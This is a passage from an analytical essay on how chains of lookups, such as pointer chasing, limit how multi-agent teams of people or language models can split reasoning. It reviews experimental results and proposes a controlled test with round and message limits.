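This theorem assumes a truly random function. Cryptographers routinely replace it with a real hash function, but this is a heuristic. Researchers have found constructions that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real hash function, though these examples were designed to fail. The paper argues that its function resembles functions already used in practice, so a shortcut for it would be surprising. Proving that there is no shortcut, without assuming a random function, faces the same obstacle as proving the one-versus-two-cycles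 conjecture.

### How the layout of facts changes the problem

How the facts are divided among workers can matter as much as the order of the blocks did in those two constructions. Suppose ten workers each hold a random share of a table's entries, and one of them receives a question that requires following 20 pointers. At each step, the next entry belongs to a different worker nine times out of ten, so about 18 of the 20 steps require passing the question to another worker.

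If the entries are stored in the order of the chain, almost no steps pass from one worker to another. A tenth of a large table holds far more than 20 entries, so a single worker can follow the whole chain unless it crosses the boundary between two shares. More generally, if each pointer stays within the same worker's share 95% of the time, a chain of 20 passes between workers about once.

Whoever divides the facts among workers usually has to do so before knowing the questions, and an arrangement that suits one kind of question can scatter the facts needed for another. For example, sorting a genealogy by family keeps the facts needed to find "the father of her grandfather" with one worker, but does little to keep together those needed to find "the employer of her father's landlord".

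How the input is divided between agents also matters for tasks with short summaries. Two agents can combine a long list of swaps with a single seven-bit report if each holds an unbroken half. This doesn't work in the hard case that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use, where the agents hold alternate swaps. Parity avoids this problem because the order of the bits doesn't matter.

*Complete Classifications for the Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (Tesson and Thérien, 2005) covers patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. It shows that when a text is divided between two parties in the worst way, the number of bits they must exchange to recognise such a pattern is either constant, logarithmic in the text's length or proportional to it. Parity is in the constant class. Deciding whether the first vowel in a text is an "a" is in the logarithmic class, because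 each party only has to say where its first vowel is and whether it's an "a". The alternating swaps are in the linear class, so a task that needs few states can still require a lot of communication when workers divide it.

### Where real work might lie

Questions that combine several facts are the closest everyday equivalent of pointer chasing. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. No formula gives a person's father or birthday, so the tables that list them are close to random. But this chain has only two steps, and saving one of them is rarely worth sending a large part of a table.

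Some of these tables also have short summaries. Another of their examples is to find the country where Alan Turing was born by first finding the city. With 10,000 cities and 200 countries, a list of every city's country takes about 76,000 bits, and a worker could send it before anyone had found Turing's city.

Tracing a program can fall anywhere in the range, depending on what the program does. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention evaluating Python code as a case of state tracking, but their theorem covers only a fixed, finite set of effects. A program with ten 64-bit variables has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible states. When a program adds up a list, one number summarizes any stretch, but a program that repeatedly replaces i with the i-th entry of an array is chasing pointers.

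Finished proofs are easy to divide among checkers because each lemma's assumptions and conclusion are written down. Finding a proof is harder to divide, but a mathematician can derive a theorem from a lemma that nobody has proved yet. This amounts to guessing the midpoint of the chain, and it works well if there are only a few plausible lemmas.

Research has a similar structure when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If every experiment has three possible outcomes, a laboratory can prepare three follow-ups in advance. Preparing for four results in a row takes 81 plans, unless different outcomes lead to the same next experiment. An unexpected observation may call for a follow-up that the laboratory did not prepare.

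These comparisons with proofs and research are inferred from how the work is organised. The theorems don't measure how long such chains are in practice or how well they compress.

The length of a language model's written reasoning is a poor measure of how hard a task is to divide. In the model from Tomlinson and colleagues, deciding whether a long list contains more ones than zeros takes far more tokens than following a short chain of pointers. Yet the short chain is much harder to divide than the list, since ten workers could split a list of a million bits and each report a count in 17 bits.

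Tomlinson and colleagues also point out that many widely used benchmarks have no clear measure of problem size. Researchers can report that a model solved the same problems with, say, 30% fewer tokens, but not how the amount of reasoning required grows with problem size.

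## What experiments with people and language models show

No published experiment appears to split pointer tables between people or language models and vary the number of rounds allowed. The closest tests measure how accurately people and models follow a chain or pass work to each other. The steps usually follow an order fixed in advance, so the tests provide more evidence about mistakes than about how many rounds a task needs.

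### Too few rounds or too many mistakes

Mistakes in individual steps can make a team fail on a long chain even when it has enough rounds. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, all 20 steps of a chain are right 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 36%. A graph of accuracy against chain length would slope downwards in both cases, and readers could easily mistake the slope for evidence of a limit on depth.

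A team that runs out of rounds before reaching the end of the chain needs more rounds, while a team that follows the whole chain but makes a mistake needs more reliable workers. Suppose five workers each look up every pointer and take a majority vote. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the team gets 20 steps right about 98% of the time, compared with 36% for one worker per pointer. The five lookups happen in parallel, so voting need not add any steps to the chain. The gain would be much smaller if the workers tended to make the same mistakes.

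### Following facts held by different agents

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their theory of multi-agent reasoning on questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", but with chains of 4 to 20 relationships. Each test used 100, 200 or 500 facts, which involved 50 people and 20 kinds of relationship. The main models were two versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

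In the first method, iterative querying, each worker holds 20 facts and a manager asks for one link at a time. In the second method, eight agents each read all the facts and answer the whole question, and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

Iterative querying was generally more accurate than majority voting. Its advantage grew with the number of links and was clearer with 500 facts. With four links, majority voting was sometimes more accurate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that in those cases the risk of a mistake in each round outweighed the difficulty of finding facts in a long list. They ran each setting 100 times, so a gap of a few percentage points could also be due to chance.

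Workers can also make mistakes when they have nothing to report. With 500 facts there are 25 workers, and in each round 24 of them should answer "Not Found". If each wrongly offers a name 1% of the time, the manager receives at least one false answer in 21% of rounds. In the paper's recall test, dividing a short list among workers sometimes did worse than voting, and the paper suggests that workers without the right item may have invented an answer there too.

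The measured depth of iterative querying rose with the number of links, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers had hard-coded the method so that the manager had to ask for one link at a time. The result therefore shows that the models could carry out a sequential procedure, but it does not show whether they needed one.

Communication is also not a real constraint in the test. Twenty facts take only about 310 bits to specify, so every worker could send all of its facts to the manager in one message. The voting agents show that all 500 facts fit into one model's input. A team could therefore answer in one round of messages, although the manager would have to follow the whole chain itself.

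The comparison also does not hold the amount of work constant. For 20 links and 500 facts, iterative querying makes 500 calls to workers, plus the manager's own calls, while majority voting makes eight. Some of the advantage may come from giving each call a shorter and easier task.

In a test from the same paper, workers can use a tree to find the parity of strings of 16 to 512 bits, combining results in groups of four. This was consistently more accurate than voting, particularly on longer strings. In a separate test of different group sizes, more communication generally reduced the measured depth, which was the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) used at each level, summed over all levels. At the highest levels of communication, depth rose slightly because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure.

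A further test, on swaps of five balls, is less useful as evidence for trees. According to the managers' published prompts, each worker started from the positions the previous worker left, so the work was sequential. In principle, workers could have summarized separate stretches of swaps without waiting for each other.

### Asking first or sending the whole table

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) comes closer to the trade-off in the pointer-chasing theorems. In its lookup test, one agent knows an error code and another holds a manual with a yes-or-no decision for every code. This is a two-step chain with a one-bit answer. The first agent can ask about its code and wait for a reply, or the second can save a round by sending the whole manual without knowing the code.

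Chu and Shen ran the test on two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, with manuals of 16 or 64 entries. The messages were limited to 64 tokens in total. Both models answered all 100 test questions correctly when the first agent could ask a question, and 74 when it couldn't. When both agents knew the code from the start, the models answered all 100 correctly either way, so the difference came from not knowing which entry mattered.

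The number of tokens needed to save the round depended heavily on the message format. The original format labeled each decision with a code such as "E017", so it took several tokens to convey one bit. A more compact code let the agent send a complete 64-entry manual within the same limit. The larger Qwen model then answered all 50 sampled questions correctly without asking first.

A manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the model that received it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When the model could ask for what it needed first, it answered all 25 with a limit of 64 tokens. In principle, the question and reply need 11 bits. The model also answered all 25 questions from the complete manual when Chu and Shen raised its reasoning allowance from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Saving a round of communication can therefore require more reasoning from the receiver, and the two-party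 model does not count that reasoning.

Asking first helps only if the agent reliably asks. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the second agent sent labelled entries without being asked.

The same study shows that a short report can lose essential information even when everyone reports accurately. Suppose one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only report a 50% probability of a match, but they can determine whether the connectors match by telling each other the types. In a larger test of whether products met orders, combining such probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave all 60. Workers in a decomposition face the same problem if they report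 only an answer to their own subquestion when the next worker needs the details behind it.

### People who have ten minutes each

Ought's relay experiment tested how well people can continue work from notes. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*). Each person had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to somebody who had not seen the problem.

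The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers in the relay spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, but spread this time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 people and failed. A bug in one line of code remained until the end, probably because nobody could understand the program and find the error in ten minutes. In another case, the answer was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

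One participant recalled receiving ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. Participants made progress more easily when the notes described a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some groups began marking which notes to ignore, and some participants used their turns to tidy the document and write down the next steps.

The time limit therefore restricts how much a worker can receive. Suppose a problem takes one person an hour. If each newcomer spends six of their ten minutes reading, only four remain for new work, and the relay needs 15 people. If reading takes nine minutes, it needs 60. The total reading time grows with the number of handovers, even if nobody makes a mistake.

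Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay teams with people working alone. They concluded only that inexperienced relay players were probably less efficient, and that practice might improve their strategies. Goldhaber later said the experiment showed little about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulties. The experiment also tested workers arranged in a line, not a tree. Ought moved on to tree-structured decompositions in 2019, using software called Mosaic.

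### Whether splitting a question helps language models

A team of models usually uses more computation than a single model, which makes its advantage hard to interpret. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same maximum number of tokens for intermediate reasoning. They used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and restricted one set to questions with four links. In the main team design, a planner divides the question into ordered steps, workers handle one step each and pass on their results, and another model writes the answer.

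Averaged over four models and both sets of questions, the results were:

| Token limit | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The paper discounts the results at 100 tokens because the models had too little room to reason usefully. At higher limits, the single agent had the best average, but debate beat it by 47.0% to 41.9% on four-link questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens. In this version of debate, two models give answers and criticise each other before a third chooses an answer, so this comparison doesn't test cross-examination of a written path.

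Some of the team's failures happened after it had found the answer. On four-link questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right as a single agent but wrong as a sequence of workers 124 times. In 23 of those cases, the workers mentioned the correct answer in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Conversely, the workers were right and the single agent wrong 72 times, and in nine of those cases the single agent had mentioned the right answer and then dropped it.

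Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. A message computed from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. An ideal reader of the whole text therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models don't use long or confusing text perfectly, so a team may help. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent still did better, but at 70% the sequence of workers was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the workers ahead.

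This comparison doesn't test the two-party bounds, because the single agent can see all the input the team can. It suggests that splitting a short chain is usually a poor choice when one model can read the whole input. The case for a team is stronger when the input is too large or messy for one model, or when no single participant is allowed to see all of it.

In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different parts of the evidence for a question and compared free conversation with a format that separates requests, evidence and answers. Across five models, the format reduced communication by 45% to 73% and raised the average score by 0.8 to 7.4 points out of 100. The number of tokens that agents choose to send is thus a poor estimate of how much communication a task requires. The study groups questions as simple or complex rather than by chain length, so it can't show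 how the number of rounds grows with depth.

### Longer routes between agents

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tests whether agents can pass messages reliably over long distances. Each of 25 agents gets an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. It must send its message to the agent with the right key, through other agents if necessary, and get the decrypted text back. All the agents do this at once. Each can see the layout of the network and knows who holds the key to its message.

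The researchers arranged the agents in a line, in a ring, around a central hub, or in two groups whose members could contact only the other group. They placed the keys as far away as possible. The table gives the share of agents that recovered their messages when using a fixed message format. The last row gives the minimum number of model calls needed to complete the task.

| Model | Line | Ring | Hub | Two groups |
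|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36% | 57% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 85% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Fewest calls | 624 | 600 | 96 | 100 |

Several models that made no mistakes around a hub had trouble with the line and the ring. A constant error rate per message doesn't explain this. In the line, each agent's request and reply together take about 25 messages, so a success rate of 36% would correspond to about 96% reliability per message. The hub arrangement takes about four messages per agent, so at the same reliability about 85% of agents should succeed there, but all of them succeeded. One possible reason is that an agent on the outside of the hub has only one neighbour, so it can't choose the wrong direction, whereas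 most agents in a line can.

The message format also mattered, but its effect varied. Letting agents write freely raised Qwen3.8-27B from 55% to 96% in the line but lowered Gemma4-31B from 89% to 77% in the ring. Some successful teams did much unnecessary work. GLM-5.2 made 1,248 calls in the line with the fixed format, twice the minimum, and about 45% of its messages were duplicates.

This tests distance rather than pointer chasing, because every agent knows the route before it starts. An agent following a hidden chain would face the same risk of losing or misdirecting messages and would also have to wait to learn where to go next. Encouragingly, the best models completed two dozen handovers in a row most of the time.

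### Chains inside a single model

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions from the innermost brackets outwards. In one setting it wrote out each intermediate result, and in another it gave the answer immediately. A third added blank tokens before the answer, which gave the model more computation but no intermediate results to read.

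| Levels of nesting | Step by step | Direct answer | Direct answer with blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Blank tokens did not help, so the gain came from writing the steps down. But if each further level had been as reliable as the first, accuracy would have been 44% for two levels and 29% for three, and it fell faster than that. More complicated expressions also made the individual steps harder. The share of responses with the wrong number of steps or faulty formatting, such as unmatched brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%.

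EleutherAI also tried a branching task, in which the model split a function into simpler calls and later combined the results. Splitting raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% at the first level, but only from 0% to 0.9% at the third. On a set of word problems with five possible answers, accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing, even with worked examples. The group suggested that some steps in the examples were still too difficult for the model. These results come from an old, weak model and don't show how well current models can decompose questions.

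More recent models can follow a few links without writing anything down. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best could reliably follow chains of five or six lookups this way. Repeating the question helped GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only a little. One repeat raised its score by 5.5 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 10.6), and further repeats had no clear effect. Like the blank tokens, repetition gives a model more text to process in parallel but does not let it write down a pointer to use in the next step.

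Five or six links is far fewer than pointer doubling allows in theory. As described earlier, four transformer layers are enough for six hops in a suitable task, and small transformers with six layers learned to handle about sixteen hops. Large language models have many more layers but probably don't use them for doubling on ordinary lists of facts, though the tasks differ and the small models were trained specifically on theirs.

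Models can attempt longer searches with tools and written reasoning. *AgentHop* (2026) evaluates 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 1,011 questions that require following citations between scientific papers. Every model has the same limits on turns (20), tokens (200,000) and tool calls, which makes the models easy to compare. To measure the depth of the questions, an experimenter would have to lower the turn limit and leave the others unchanged.

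### An experiment that would test the prediction

A direct test could use two tables of 16,384 random entries each, so that naming an entry takes 14 bits. Each of two agents would hold one table and could run code on it, which would keep reading errors from dominating the results. The chain would alternate between the tables, as in the standard problem, and the agents would have to name the last pointer.

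The experimenter would vary the number of steps k, the number of workers w, the message cap b and the number of rounds R. In the strictest setting, each of the two agents could send 14 bits per round. Software should enforce this limit by accepting only a number from 1 to 16,384, because a limit in words or tokens would let the agents send much more information. It should also deliver all messages at fixed times, so that they couldn't communicate through silence or delay.

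Long chains through random tables tend to cycle, as Fischer and colleagues noted. With 100 entries per table, a chain of 20 steps revisits an entry about 60% of the time, so the test would contain fewer real steps than it appears to. With 16,384 entries, even a chain of 64 steps revisits one only about 6% of the time, and the experimenter can discard those cases and draw new tables. In small tables, a wrong path may also soon rejoin the right one and hide a mistake.

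Each setting also needs a control with the same tables, agents and message cap but no limit on rounds. Suppose a team answers correctly 5% of the time with 15 rounds for a 16-step chain. If the control is right 85% of the time, the missing round probably caused the low score. If the control also scores 5%, the agents are making too many mistakes for the test to measure the effect of limiting rounds. A second control could put the whole chain in one agent's table. The difference between the two controls would show how many errors come from handovers.

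The three views make these predictions:

| Steps in the chain | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed with short messages | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Rounds needed with pointer doubling | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Table entries a debate judge opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy without a round limit, if each step is 99% reliable | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

If depth must match the length of the chain, accuracy should jump sharply when messages are short. For 16 steps, it should stay near zero up to 15 rounds and rise to about 85% at 16. Further rounds should make little difference unless the agents use them to check their work. At this table size, Viola's theorem rules out a team that saves a round and is always right, because such a team would have to exchange more than 2,048 bits, and even 63 rounds would allow only 1,764. The theorem doesn't rule out a team that saves a round and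 is sometimes right, but the known methods would succeed only a few percent of the time.

To test the view that logarithmic depth is enough, the experimenter could divide each table among 32 workers and let any worker question any other. For pointer doubling, each worker with part of the first table would request 512 entries at a time, which takes about 7,200 bits. The cap should be somewhat higher, because some workers will receive more questions than others. Each doubling of the chain's length should then add two rounds. Gradually lowering b would show where this advantage disappears.

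The experiment should have two versions, one in which the model workers follow doubling instructions supplied by software and one in which they choose their own method. If they succeed only with the instructions, the bandwidth is sufficient but they have not found the method on their own. Failure in both versions could still be due to mistakes, so each version needs its own control without a round limit.

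For debate, the models would use cross-examination, and some of the written paths would contain one wrong pointer followed by correct lookups. The judge's accuracy should stay roughly constant as the chain gets longer, whereas a judge who checks one random step would find a single error half as often each time the chain's length doubles. The opponent needs to recheck its findings because, if it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, a 64-step path with one error will produce 0.63 false alarms on average. The test would not measure the problem of obfuscated arguments, since every step is easy to check.

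For random tables with strict message limits, theory already answers much of the question. If a two-agent team regularly solved a 16-step chain in 15 rounds, the experimenter should first suspect an information leak between the agents. The results for real work are less certain. The same software could be used with company records, legal references or parts of a program in place of the random tables, divided between the agents in the same way. If accuracy no longer jumps when the number of rounds reaches the number of steps, the agents may have found a short summary or guessed the intermediate results. Replacing the names in the records with arbitrary labels would help distinguish these explanations, because it keeps the links between the records but prevents the models from using what they already know.
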